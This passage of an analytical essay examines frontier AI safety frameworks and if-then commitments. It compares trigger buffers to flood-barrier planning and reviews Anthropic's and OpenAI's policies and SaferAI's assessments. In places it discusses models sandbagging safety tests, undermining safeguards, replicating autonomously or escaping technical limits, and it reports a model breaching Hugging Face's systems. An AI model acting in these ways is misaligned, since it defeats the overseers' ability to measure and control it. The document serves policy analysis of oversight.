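The trigger level depends on lead time. Suppose the present barrier is adequate until the sea has risen 60 centimetres. A new barrier would take 20 years from the decision: five to secure agreement and money, five to design and ten to build. If the planners think the sea could rise by at most one centimetre a year, they have to allow for 20 centimetres in that time, so they have to decide when the rise reaches 40 centimetres. If they finish the design in advance, the lead time falls to 15 years and the trigger can move to 45 centimetres.

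The planners don't need to know when the sea will reach 40 centimetres. The same trigger works whether that takes 40 years, at one centimetre a year, or a century, at four millimetres. But to set the trigger, they do need to forecast the fastest plausible rise. If the sea rose by 1.5 centimetres a year, it would pass the barrier's limit a little over 13 years after the decision, leaving the city inadequately protected for more than six years. The buffers in frontier safety frameworks depend on the same kind of subtraction.

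Planners can also add a warning before the trigger. *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea level rise* (2018), which uses flooding in New Zealand as its case, distinguishes an early signal, a trigger at which people begin to change course, and the harmful threshold they want to avoid. It defines signals and triggers by several floods reaching a certain height within a set monitoring period, because a cluster of high floods is better evidence of changed conditions than a single one, which may be due to chance. However, planners then wait longer for their evidence, and they have to count that wait as part of the lead time.

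The last part of an adaptive plan is review. If monitoring shows that the plan can no longer achieve its purpose, or if the goals change, Walker wants planners to reassess the plan itself. His diagram of the method includes unforeseen events, the actions of others and changing preferences. In the imaginary city, engineers might discover that the ground under the barrier is sinking, which was not one of the plan's signposts. A sensible planner would respond without waiting for the sea to reach 40 centimetres.

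So a list of numeric triggers can be part of a forward-looking plan. The planners derived the numbers by working backwards from the harm, looked for ways the plan could fail, and expected to have missed some. A second city could copy the 40-centimetre trigger into its own manual without doing any of this, but its planners, unlike the first city's, would not know when to change it.

Anyone can read a tide gauge, and flood planners can watch the sea rise over decades. A dangerous AI capability is harder to measure and may appear abruptly. Adaptive planning shows that triggers and foresight are compatible, but it doesn't show whether AI developers can make the combination work.

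### If-then commitments and the state's part

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (August 2026) apply this kind of planning to AI in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They argue that governments mostly try to predict AI risks, rank them by likelihood and impact, and prepare for those at the top. They note that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but that the preparations did not account for people spreading Covid-19 without symptoms.

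They say that if-then commitments "partially escape" this reliance on prediction, because the developer decides who will act and how without predicting when. "Partially" seems right, and there are further reasons that the paper does not give. A developer still has to guess which capabilities belong on the list and, as in the flood example, how quickly a model might move from the trigger to the danger.

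Mengesha and colleagues focus more on what the commitments leave out. A developer's threshold triggers only that developer's own measures, and nobody can reliably confirm that a model has crossed it. Disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether a model has reached it, can block joint action. Without verification and enforcement, they argue, developers tend to abandon voluntary restraint to keep up with rivals. Someone has to check the claims, compel action, receive reports and respond to emergencies, but neither the commitments nor incident-reporting laws specify how the state should do this.

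To find out what a state would need, they built a library of 28 scenarios covering biological threats, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and concentration of power, chosen for variety rather than likelihood. For each government capability, they asked whether it would help in a given scenario, whether the government could improvise it in time and whether anything could replace it. They judged that all but one of the 13 capabilities they rated needed preparation beforehand. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so a government with most of them might still be unable to respond.

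These rankings are provisional, as the team acknowledges. It rated only a fifth of the 65 capabilities it had identified, at most twice each, and relied on its own judgement instead of a panel of experts. The team also acknowledges that its method specifies no triggers, so a government can use it to decide which capabilities to have ready but not when to invest in them. An if-then commitment has triggers but lacks this list of what to have ready.

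Mengesha and colleagues also warn that writing better scenarios may not fix incomplete lists, because the choice of scenarios limits what planners can find. In the mid-2000s, US planners used 15 scenarios to draw up a national list of emergency capabilities. Twelve were about terrorism, and according to the paper, that fixed set went on shaping the list long after the threats had changed. The scenarios began as a form of foresight but became more like a checklist because nobody replaced them.

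### Five questions about a trigger list

The following questions about trigger lists are this reference's own synthesis of the literatures on safety culture, anticipatory governance and adaptive planning, which don't provide a ready-made test. Nobody has validated them, and they are better for examining a developer's conduct than for scoring it.

1. Does the trigger leave time to respond? An anticipatory developer starts from the harm and subtracts the time that it needs to prepare safeguards. A calculative developer may react faithfully when a model reaches the trigger, but find that the trigger was too close to the danger.

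2. Does the developer revise the list by looking for hazards that are not on it? A new version of a framework isn't enough, since the developer may only have reworded its old thresholds. One would want to see people searching for ways in which the list could fail, as in Walker's third step, and changing it when they find some.

3. Do signs off the list prompt action? In the flood example, the sinking ground mattered although no trigger covered it. A calculative developer may notice such a sign and record it, but carry on because the model has not met any stated condition.

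4. Does the developer settle doubt about a measurement toward caution? Waiting for certainty uses up lead time. If a test can't rule out a dangerous capability, an anticipatory developer begins to prepare its safeguards, while a calculative one may treat the absence of a clear result as permission to continue. Caution of this sort doesn't commit the developer to precaution about the technology as a whole.

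5. Do outsiders help to set the list? For Guston, the public should have a part in deciding which futures matter. Walker gives a more practical reason, which is that planners need stakeholders to help them identify the conditions for success, and from these they work out how the plan could fail. Inviting comments on a finished list would be a weak form of this.

The second and third questions come closest to Hudson's distinction, because they concern what lies outside the list. A developer with a calculative culture could still do well on the first and fourth by following good rules carefully. The fifth has more to do with anticipatory governance than with the ladder. A company could be proactive in Hudson's sense, constantly looking for new dangers, and still decide by itself which dangers the rest of society should worry about.

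## The argument that committing in advance is forward-looking

METR, Karnofsky and Anthropic have each made part of the case that if-then commitments are a form of foresight. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Safeguards take longer to build than the warning that a new capability gives.
2. People can describe the capabilities that would call for these safeguards before any model has them.
3. A buffer can make the trigger fire early enough.
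4. The promise changes what a developer does before any trigger fires, through hiring, budgets and roadmaps.

If safeguards are slow to build, a developer that waits for a dangerous model before starting on them will be unprepared. A good description of the danger and a large enough buffer would let it prepare better. But a company could accept this, publish a list of triggers and still do nothing until a model reached one. The argument that committing in advance is forward-looking therefore also needs evidence that the commitment changes what companies do before then.

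### Slow safeguards and short warnings

In remarks Anthropic published for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI models to an imaginary line of cars. Each new car might suddenly gain a dangerous ability, such as accelerating to supersonic speed. The carmaker would have to think about brakes before that ability appeared. AI developers find out what a model can do by testing it, so they may get no warning until the model exists.

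Anthropic's "ASL-3" safeguards give some idea of how long the work takes. In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic expected the security measures alone to change every aspect of its employees' daily work. Staff would get only temporary access, with the fewest permissions they needed, and more than one person would have to authorise that access. Anthropic was still building the safeguards against misuse in October 2024. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, twenty months after publishing its first policy, though it might have worked faster if one of its models had needed protection sooner.

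A sceptic can object that dangerous capabilities may arrive gradually, over years of visible improvement. In that case, a developer could wait until it understood the danger and then build the right protection, instead of spending money early on a guess.

The usual reply is that nobody knows how gradual the change will be, and being late is worse than being early. This is convincing for protection against theft, because a developer can't recall stolen weights. It is less convincing for limits on use, which a developer can tighten after release as long as it runs the model on its own computers. Even then, the damage done in the meantime could be very large if the danger is a biological weapon.

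Some safeguards raise the opposite problem, because no realistic warning would be long enough. Anthropic (2026) cites a RAND report on protecting model weights from top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND called that level of security "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from the national security community. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) had already said that if a model could cause human extinction, or hasten that danger by automating AI research, adequate protection might require advances in basic science whose timing cannot be predicted. METR suggested that a developer might then commit to an indefinite pause.

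The premise is probably true of the safeguards that matter most, but at the top of the scale it makes the promise harder to keep. A company can start early on a problem that nobody knows how to solve, but it cannot honestly promise to finish on time, only to stop if the safeguards aren't ready.

### Describing a capability before it exists

Developers have described several dangerous capabilities in advance, some of them quite precisely. In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, used the examples of help with biological weapons and "autonomous replication and adaptation", a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new challenges in the outside world. METR could say what protection each capability would require without knowing which model would have it, or when.

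Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* defines a capability threshold as AI that makes a developer's software progress three times as fast. An AI would reach the threshold if, with its help, the computing power needed to train a given model halved every 4 months instead of every 12. The definition concerns an effect on the world, so nobody has to foresee how the AI would produce it.

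It is harder to say in advance which tests would reveal a capability, or which safeguards would be sufficient. Anthropic's first policy defined ASL-3 in some detail and left the levels above it mostly blank. Anthropic promised to describe the next set of dangerous capabilities before it began any work that required ASL-3 safeguards. By the end of 2025 its policy included a higher biological threshold, for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. But in February 2026 Anthropic said its higher safety levels were still largely undefined. In version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, Anthropic says it can't yet give highly specific detail on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

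A list can get vaguer further into the future and still show foresight. The planners of a tidal barrier don't need a finished design for the next one. A developer only has to fill in the details early enough to act on them, so this premise depends on the size of the buffer.

Karnofsky states two deeper limits in his Carnegie Endowment primer. One is that the most important risks may be ones nobody has thought of yet, in which case today's commitments could later look irrelevant. Developers' own lists of risks give this worry some support. According to METR, at the end of 2025 Meta's framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind's also covered harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research and misaligned models, although both companies were trying to foresee the same technology. Anthropic reported in 2024 that experts reasonably disagreed about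 priorities even within the relatively established field of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Karnofsky's other limit concerns harms that build up from many small incidents. If-then commitments suit dangers that a developer can and should prevent, such as a single catastrophic attack. But if chatbots made millions of people slightly worse at judging the news, no single model would have crossed a line, and there might be no clear moment when the harm began. Karnofsky thinks people may handle such risks best by noticing bad trends and reacting to them, rather than by committing in advance.

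He answers the worry about unforeseen risks by pointing out that one safeguard can protect against many hazards. His example is strong security for the model's weights, which would help against a weapons programme, a criminal group or a danger nobody has described yet, as long as the danger depends on someone stealing the model.

The reply works well for security but less well for other safeguards. A filter that blocks questions about making pathogens won't stop a model from manipulating voters. Securing a model's weights doesn't help much when the harm comes from people using the product as the company intended, which is often how small harms add up. Karnofsky doesn't claim otherwise, since he excludes such harms from the scheme. The premise is still useful in a narrower form, which is that developers can describe some catastrophic capabilities in advance, and part of their preparation for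 these will help against others.

### How early the trigger must fire

A buffer has to leave enough time to build the protection, as in the example of the tidal barrier. Suppose a developer needs eight months to build its safeguards and tests its models every three months. A model could pass the trigger the day after a test, and the developer would not learn of it for another three months. So the developer has to set the trigger at a level that models reach at least 11 months before they become dangerous.

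The trigger level depends on how fast the models improve. If measured ability doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) over a lead time of *L* months. The developer divides the dangerous level by this factor to get the trigger level. With a lead time of 11 months and a doubling every 7 months, the factor is 2^(11/7), or about 3, so the trigger must be about one third of the dangerous level. If ability doubles every 4 months, the factor is 2^(11/4), or about 6.7, and the trigger must be about one seventh of the dangerous level.

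Both doubling times come from estimates of the length of task that AI models can complete. METR estimated in 2025 that the length of software task the best models complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), put the doubling time at roughly four months. Neither figure measures skill at helping someone build a weapon, for which there is no agreed unit. The example shows how sensitive a trigger is to the pace of progress, but it is not suitable for setting a real one.

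A buffer can also become too small without any change in its wording if ability grows faster than expected. A developer might set its trigger at one third of the dangerous level, expecting ability to double every seven months. If ability began to double every four months instead, the developer would have a little over six months of warning. Three of those months could pass before the next test, leaving just over three months for a job that takes eight.

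Test error means the trigger has to be lower still. A model may do badly on a test because the testers didn't find the right prompts, tools or extra training to bring out what it can do. If a test may miss half of a model's ability, the developer has to halve the trigger to be safe, to about one sixth of the dangerous level in the slower case and about one thirteenth in the faster one. The table gives the trigger as a percentage of the dangerous level, assuming in every case that safeguards take eight months.

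| Situation | Ability doubles every 7 months | Ability doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate tests every 3 months | 34% | 15% |
| Accurate tests every 6 months | 25% | 9% |
| Tests every 3 months that may miss half of the ability | 17% | 7% |
| Accurate tests every 3 months, and the developer pauses at the trigger | 74% | 59% |

In the last row, the developer stops improving its models when it learns that one has reached the trigger, and builds the safeguards during the pause. The buffer then only has to cover the wait for the next test. A credible promise to pause therefore greatly reduces the need for foresight, though the delay could last eight months. If the developer isn't prepared to pause, it needs a much earlier trigger.

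Anthropic's first buffer was sixfold, with a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, so in the worst case models could grow by another factor of 1.5 before they reached the level of concern. According to the passage that Karnofsky quotes, the buffer was meant to let training continue safely during the tests. It wasn't meant to cover all the time needed to build safeguards, so Anthropic planned to pause if a model reached the trigger before they were ready.

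OpenAI's framework treats the result of any one round of such tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. Anthropic said in 2024 that it is impossible to guarantee that a test has brought out every relevant capability. It also found no clear line between trying extremely hard to bring out an ability and training the model to have it.

Anthropic made one informal estimate of how much a model might improve after testing. The company used "yellow lines", warning tests that were easier than the "red line" capabilities it feared. After testing Claude 3 Opus, its staff guessed what three more months of work on prompts, tools and similar methods might achieve without further basic training. *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, an online discussion of the company's 2024 post, quotes them as seeing a roughly 30 percent chance that the model would pass the yellow line for autonomous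 replication. They gave the same chance of passing at least one of the lines for weapons, and 5 percent for cyber operations.

One reader asked what estimate, if any, would be high enough for Anthropic to act as if the model had already passed a yellow line. Someone who had apparently contributed to the estimates thought it reasonable to continue almost regardless of the figure, because the yellow lines were already a buffer and the sixfold margin was another. They also warned against reading too much confidence into the figures, which were meant to guide research. The reply is reasonable, but under Anthropic's rules, a model that passed a yellow line did not necessarily need new safeguards. The company could instead design a harder test that showed the model to be below the red line. That is sensible if the old test was too easy, but it also gives a company under commercial pressure a way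 to continue.

Testing more often shortens the wait, but it leaves the same people less time to make the tests good. Anthropic at first retested its most capable model every three months. Its October 2024 revision allowed six months' worth of improvements made after the main training to accumulate before a full assessment, although a fourfold rise in effective compute still required one sooner. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the company as finding that the three-month schedule forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones and better methods. The piece considers the new rule weaker and calls for a firm promise of a full assessment at least every six months.

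Moving the schedule from three months to six lowers the trigger by a factor of about 1.3 if ability doubles every seven months, and by about 1.7 if it doubles every four. The slower schedule therefore seems worthwhile if the better tests reduce the possible underestimate by more than that. Anthropic's reason could be a good one, but the slower schedule becomes harder to justify as progress speeds up.

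All of this assumes that capabilities improve smoothly. Anthropic hoped in 2024 that they would, because the company could then predict when a dangerous one might appear. *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a sample policy on METR's website, likewise has developers forecast how much training compute would take their models past a threshold. A buffer of this kind will not catch a capability that appears suddenly between two tests.

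The most serious objection, which comes from experience with biological risks, is that a buffer doesn't help much if nobody can tell where in it a model is. In 2026 Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the same results didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, and the evidence remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

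Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway. This is the cautious way to settle doubt, and it partly rescues the premise. A developer can act when it can no longer rule out danger, which happens before danger is proven and is easier to recognise. The drawback is false alarms. If a developer with four-month doublings set its trigger at 7 percent and its test proved accurate, it would begin work 15 months before the danger instead of 11. METR warned in 2023 that the field might not find tests that reliably caught early signs without constant false alarms.

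Outside reviewers have also found too little explanation of why existing thresholds are in the right place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives OpenAI's framework 25 percent on whether it uses risk modelling to show that its paired capability and safeguard thresholds keep risk within a set tolerance. The reviewers wanted OpenAI to explain in more detail, in advance, why the chosen safeguards would be enough. A buffer can make a trigger fire early enough, but the developer has to calculate its size, show the calculation and repeat it when the pace changes.

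### Conduct before any trigger fires

The defence is strongest if the commitment already changes what a company does while its models are still harmless. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* explains that if the company can't train more powerful models until it has solved certain safety problems, it has a direct commercial reason to solve them. METR likewise thought a commitment would force a developer to decide which dangers its current protections couldn't handle, what it would have to improve and which tests were most urgent.

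Karnofsky says that OpenAI's first framework explicitly discussed roadmaps for preparing safeguards. He also quotes Anthropic as saying that its security, trust and safety, red-teaming and interpretability teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of finishing the ASL-3 measures before the company had models that needed them.

Anthropic's 2024 post gives the most detail. The company reported that the policy gave it a framework for discussing project timelines, headcount and trade-offs, and that many teams' objectives connected directly to the policy. About 8 percent of all employees were working on security-related areas, after what the company called a surge of effort. All employees received quarterly updates on progress towards future safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for its ASL-3 safeguards, about seven months before activating them.

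In 2026, Anthropic concluded that its policy had given it an incentive to develop stronger safeguards. Its main example was a set of classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic said the policy had also encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies had since built similar classifiers to block content about biological weapons.

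This evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its policy works, and from Karnofsky, who when he wrote was married to the company's president and disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. The 2024 post doesn't give the share of employees who worked on security before the policy, so the 8 percent figure doesn't measure the policy's effect. Anthropic also expected the share to grow as its models became more valuable to attackers, and a company with valuable secrets would have hired security staff even without the policy.

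The classifiers are better evidence because commercial self-interest explains them less well. They cost money to build and can annoy customers by blocking harmless questions, so a company that cared only about sales would have had little reason to build such elaborate ones for a danger it hadn't yet confirmed. A company worried about its reputation or a future lawsuit might still have built them. Anthropic's 2026 assessment is also more believable than an ordinary press release because the company lists what failed alongside what worked.

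The thresholds probably influenced what Anthropic prepared and when, but nobody outside the company can measure how much. The evidence for other developers is much weaker. Karnofsky's remark about OpenAI concerns what its framework contained, which tells us less than evidence of what its staff did.

In the 2023 explanation, the incentive came from the threat of having to stop. If staff doubt that the company would pause, they have less to lose by missing a safeguard deadline, so the incentive weakens. Anthropic now hopes to get a similar effect from public goals that it grades itself on, and in version 3.4 of its policy it calls its recommendations for the whole industry the "north star" for planning safeguards. These goals may well guide hiring and budgets too. The dispute over Anthropic's 2026 policy is partly about whether they do so as strongly as a binding rule would.

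### Agreement among people who disagree about timing

If-then commitments also have political appeal. In 2024 Karnofsky called the biological example a possible compromise between people who expect the capability very soon and people who expect it in the distant future, if ever. The first group would expect the commitment to lead to important safeguards before long, while the second would expect it to involve little more than running some tests. METR made the same argument in 2023 about people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry.

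A hypothetical example shows why this could work. Suppose a set of safeguards costs 100 units and the tests cost 2. Someone who sees a 70 percent chance that the safeguards will be needed expects to pay 72, while a sceptic who puts the chance at 5 percent expects to pay 7. They can sign the same promise as long as both think the safeguards would be worth the cost if the danger were real, and they can use the tests to find out who was right.

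If-then commitments have an advantage over plans that begin with a forecast, because a government that first had to settle when dangerous AI would arrive might argue for years before acting. The commitments also turn a general dispute about whether AI is dangerous into narrower questions about what would count as dangerous and how anyone would know. Karnofsky hoped they could do the same for the argument over releasing model weights publicly.

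But the buffer makes the compromise less attractive to sceptics. They agreed to act if a model became dangerous, and with a buffer they have to act when a model reaches one third or one seventh of the dangerous level. They may expect models to reach that point soon and then stop improving. If our sceptic puts the chance of reaching the early trigger at 60 percent, the expected cost rises from 7 units to 62, so the people who disagreed about timing will now disagree about how large the buffer should be.

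METR made its claim conditional on the evaluations being sufficiently accurate. Karnofsky added that no test could completely rule out a dangerous capability, and that some people who see the risk as huge and imminent will never find the framework cautious enough. Others doubt that anyone can usefully weigh an innovation's benefits and drawbacks ahead of time. METR revised its 2023 post a month after publication because some readers feared that it presented these policies as a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause. METR also noted that its staff held different views on pausing.

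Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. It wrote in 2026 that this had mostly not happened, although it saw some effect. Because the company wasn't sure that its models had passed the thresholds, it could make only a weak case to others. People can accept the same if-then commitment and still disagree about whether its condition has been met.

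Even complete agreement about the condition wouldn't make everyone comply. Karnofsky acknowledged in 2024 that voluntary promises won't stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. As capabilities become cheaper to produce, more developers will have them, including some who have promised nothing. Responsible developers could then slow down while careless ones went ahead. He thought the scheme would eventually need regulation stricter than the rules companies would choose, and probably international coordination.

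### Frameworks as early versions

The first limitation Karnofsky listed was that the approach was new and had little mature science behind it. Developers didn't know how large the risks were, which risks they had left out or whether their safeguards were sufficient. He warned that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived after another year or two. If extremely dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, one shouldn't assume if-then commitments would be ready to contain them.

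Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, turned this weakness into an argument. He compared the frameworks to a "minimum viable product", a simple first version that a technology company releases to learn from its problems and improve it. He argued that developers should publish a rough commitment, try to follow it, find out what goes wrong and revise it.

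He was answering critics who compared the frameworks unfavourably with risk management in older industries. US nuclear regulators estimate the probability of a limited set of accidents that could damage a reactor's core. Drug regulators generally ask for studies of a drug's effects on predefined measures of health. AI developers worry about a much wider and vaguer set of dangers from models that don't exist yet. They therefore have no past incidents to count and no dangerous model to study, and the risk may already be serious by the time they have good data.

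Karnofsky thought that mature methods could take decades to develop. Some people want AI development to wait for these methods, and others want regulation to wait while development continues. He found both options unattractive given how long the wait might be. In his view, the realistic alternative to a rough commitment in 2024 was almost no risk management until the dangers were much clearer.

This fits the theory of adaptive plans, which also expects the first version to be wrong. It also partly answers the worry about unlisted hazards, because an incomplete list can be improved. But it makes the quality of the revisions very important. Karnofsky suggested that critics focus less on missing rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks, and on whether they list open questions and eventually resolve them. He conceded that there had been few public updates by December 2024.

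He acknowledged that legislators can't easily copy the method, because every change to a law means another political battle. He suggested they could require companies to publish their practices and submit to outside audits, while leaving the details open. Legislators could also set up expert institutes with limited powers that later governments could expand or reduce, depending on how much credibility the institutes had earned.

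Developers have since published more revisions. Anthropic had reached version 3.4 of its policy by July 2026, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also replaced their first versions. On Karnofsky's test of frequency, this is progress. But a safety framework can get worse for years without visible consequences, because the disaster it is meant to prevent is rare. A software company learns quickly that a new version is worse, because its customers complain or leave. When an AI developer can't meet a requirement, it can work harder on the safeguard or relax the requirement, and it will publish a new version either way. To tell whether the developer is learning, critics have to read what changed and ask what problem the change solved.

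## The argument that listed triggers are calculative

Anthropic reports that its thresholds shaped its staffing and schedules. Defenders of if-then commitments count this as preparation, but the calculative reading starts from the worry that a company that directs so much effort toward listed hazards may put very little into those missing from the list.

The argument is that developers direct attention and resources to the hazards on their list, and list only hazards they can measure. Test scores then come to stand in for the hazards, and developers treat a model that stays below the threshold as safe. Such a company manages little beyond what it has listed and measured, which is close to Hudson's description of the calculative stage. No critic seems to have made the whole argument in these terms, but several have made parts of it.

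### Attention and resources follow the list

The lists are short. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment by the nonprofit SaferAI, nine of the twelve companies with a framework monitor between two and four kinds of risk. Most don't explain why they leave others out.

Listed triggers leave out some harms that are already happening. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. No single case comes near that threshold in the growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits against companies including OpenAI and Google, which allege that chatbots encouraged self-harm in users who later died by suicide. One of the seven experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index complained of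 an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and called the prevailing focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)".

The lists also favour prevention. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that the frameworks concentrate on tests, limits on use and conditions for release, and neglect what companies and governments would have to do together if prevention failed. Some of Mengesha's examples cut across the usual categories. A cyberattack might compromise a research laboratory's biosafety procedures. A model might copy itself out of its developer's control but fail to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it was. Psychological harm might emerge among vulnerable people who use chatbots for a long time. The frameworks contain no explicit triggers or response plans for such cases.

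Mengesha blames the neglect of crisis response more on incentives than on lists of triggers. A company pays for its own standby capacity, but everyone shares the benefit, so companies buy too little of it. If that is right, they would probably neglect crisis response even without the lists.

A developer can also work on a hazard without putting it in its framework. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 but planned to address it through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Every organisation has to set priorities, and a short list of the worst dangers may be better than a long one that nobody takes seriously. The premise that the list takes resources away from other work is plausible but unproven, because testing it would require comparing what a company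 spends on listed and unlisted hazards, and no developer seems to publish those figures.

### Only measurable hazards get on the list

OpenAI is unusually open about how a hazard gets on its list. It makes a capability a "tracked category" if the capability creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- The risk is plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
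- It is measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
- It is severe, on the scale described above.
- It is "net new", meaning that people could not already bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- It is "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel the harm at once or that no feasible measure could prevent it from following.

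Three categories qualified in 2025: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests for these capabilities at every release the framework covers and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold.

Four of the criteria concern the danger itself, while measurability depends on the developer's ability to test for it. A hazard could therefore be plausible, severe, new and irreversible, and still not qualify because nobody has a good test for it.

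OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons comes close to this. In 2025 the company moved nuclear and radiological capabilities off its main list, partly because anyone trying to build a weapon faces large physical obstacles, such as getting fissile material. Another reason was that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting, which has no bearing on how bad the outcome would be. Cohere left out nuclear and radiological risks, along with self-replicating models, partly because it found the methods of existing studies immature. Anthropic acknowledged the potential risks of highly persuasive models but left persuasion out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the capability well enough.

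Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, think this is backwards. Their 2025 essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, but they speak for themselves and not for MIRI. They say a developer could justify leaving persuasion out by showing that the chance of catastrophe from it was below some figure, but a poor understanding of the risk does not show that it is small.

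### What OpenAI owes on its research categories

OpenAI's framework still includes nuclear capabilities, but now as one of five "research categories". The others are long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without human direction), sandbagging (doing worse on safety tests than in real use), autonomous replication and adaptation, and undermining safeguards. OpenAI says these capabilities either need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously, or do no direct harm but could weaken its protections against the tracked risks.

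OpenAI's duties here are mostly research. It says it will develop its account of how each capability could cause harm, improve the science of measuring these capabilities, and share summaries of its findings where feasible. It will also review the evidence periodically. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, then considers whether to recommend changes to the company's practices or to the framework.

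OpenAI also gives each research category a "potential response". For sandbagging, it might stop relying on test results and use a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. If a model with long-range autonomy was also highly capable in a tracked category, OpenAI might require a report on safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model causing harm of its own accord. These changes would be substantial, but OpenAI sets no capability thresholds for the research categories, and it doesn't promise to test every model for these capabilities or to hold back a model that has one. It therefore promises to study these hazards but makes no if-then commitment about them.

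There is one partial exception. At the "High" level for cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use, because a model that combined long-range autonomy with strong hacking skills might escape the technical limits OpenAI puts on it. OpenAI therefore has a firm duty to address an unlisted hazard, but only once a model has reached the threshold for a listed one.

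Even the firm duties leave room for discretion, because OpenAI's leadership can reject the advisory group's recommendations. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) go further in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, arguing that the framework guarantees no mitigation practices.

OpenAI has a good reply to the calculative charge, which is that naming these hazards is itself foresight. In April 2025 it wrote that a model might underperform on its safety tests or sabotage its safeguards, and it committed to studying both. A purely calculative company would have had little reason to consider dangers it couldn't yet measure.

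The reply is weaker if the hazards were closer than OpenAI thought. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was willing to accept the change to nuclear risks but strongly disliked also downgrading long-range autonomy and autonomous replication. He thought autonomy was emerging rapidly, and cited a new benchmark as evidence that models were close to replicating themselves. If he was right, OpenAI foresaw the hazard but committed to doing too little about it.

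The premise is too strong, because developers list some things they can't measure well. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement is met by a model that has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and no simple test could establish that. Google DeepMind lists thresholds for misalignment but calls them exploratory, and sets no explicit criteria for how much of that risk it would accept. More accurately, developers name many hazards and make their firmest promises about the ones they think they can test for.

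OpenAI's criteria may not last. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. By then, one of its models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Hazards nobody has named

Collman and colleagues compare AI development to walking through a minefield. People crossing one should avoid the mines they can detect, improve their detection, and find a way to avoid the mines they still can't detect. OpenAI's research categories are an attempt to improve detection. What developers promise about unknown risks in their frameworks is evidence of whether they also allow for dangers they can't yet detect.

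SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores all twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 weighted criteria, which makes 780 scores. The criteria are based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs itself. The researchers marked down promises that a company "may" do something. Two of them gave the initial scores and two others reviewed them.

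The overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the highest scorer on each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

The scores for finding unknown risks were far lower. Nine companies got 0 percent, and the other three got at most 10. Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, might reveal new risks, and Nvidia says it may test for "emerging risks". None of the twelve committed to a process for finding unknown risks.

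Meta did better on monitoring after release. It scored 50 percent for its threat-modelling exercises and workshops, and 75 percent for being ready to add entirely new kinds of risk to its assessments. But the process for adding them has a demanding trigger of its own. According to SaferAI, it starts only when a model can enable someone to carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end.

These scores come closer than any others to measuring the difference between Hudson's calculative and proactive stages, but they assess documents rather than companies' practices. SaferAI deliberately ignored research papers and reports on individual models, so a company that searched for new hazards without committing to it in its framework would still score badly. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but SaferAI could not tell from Anthropic's framework whether the practice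 had continued. The scores also involve judgement, and SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that SaferAI assessed.

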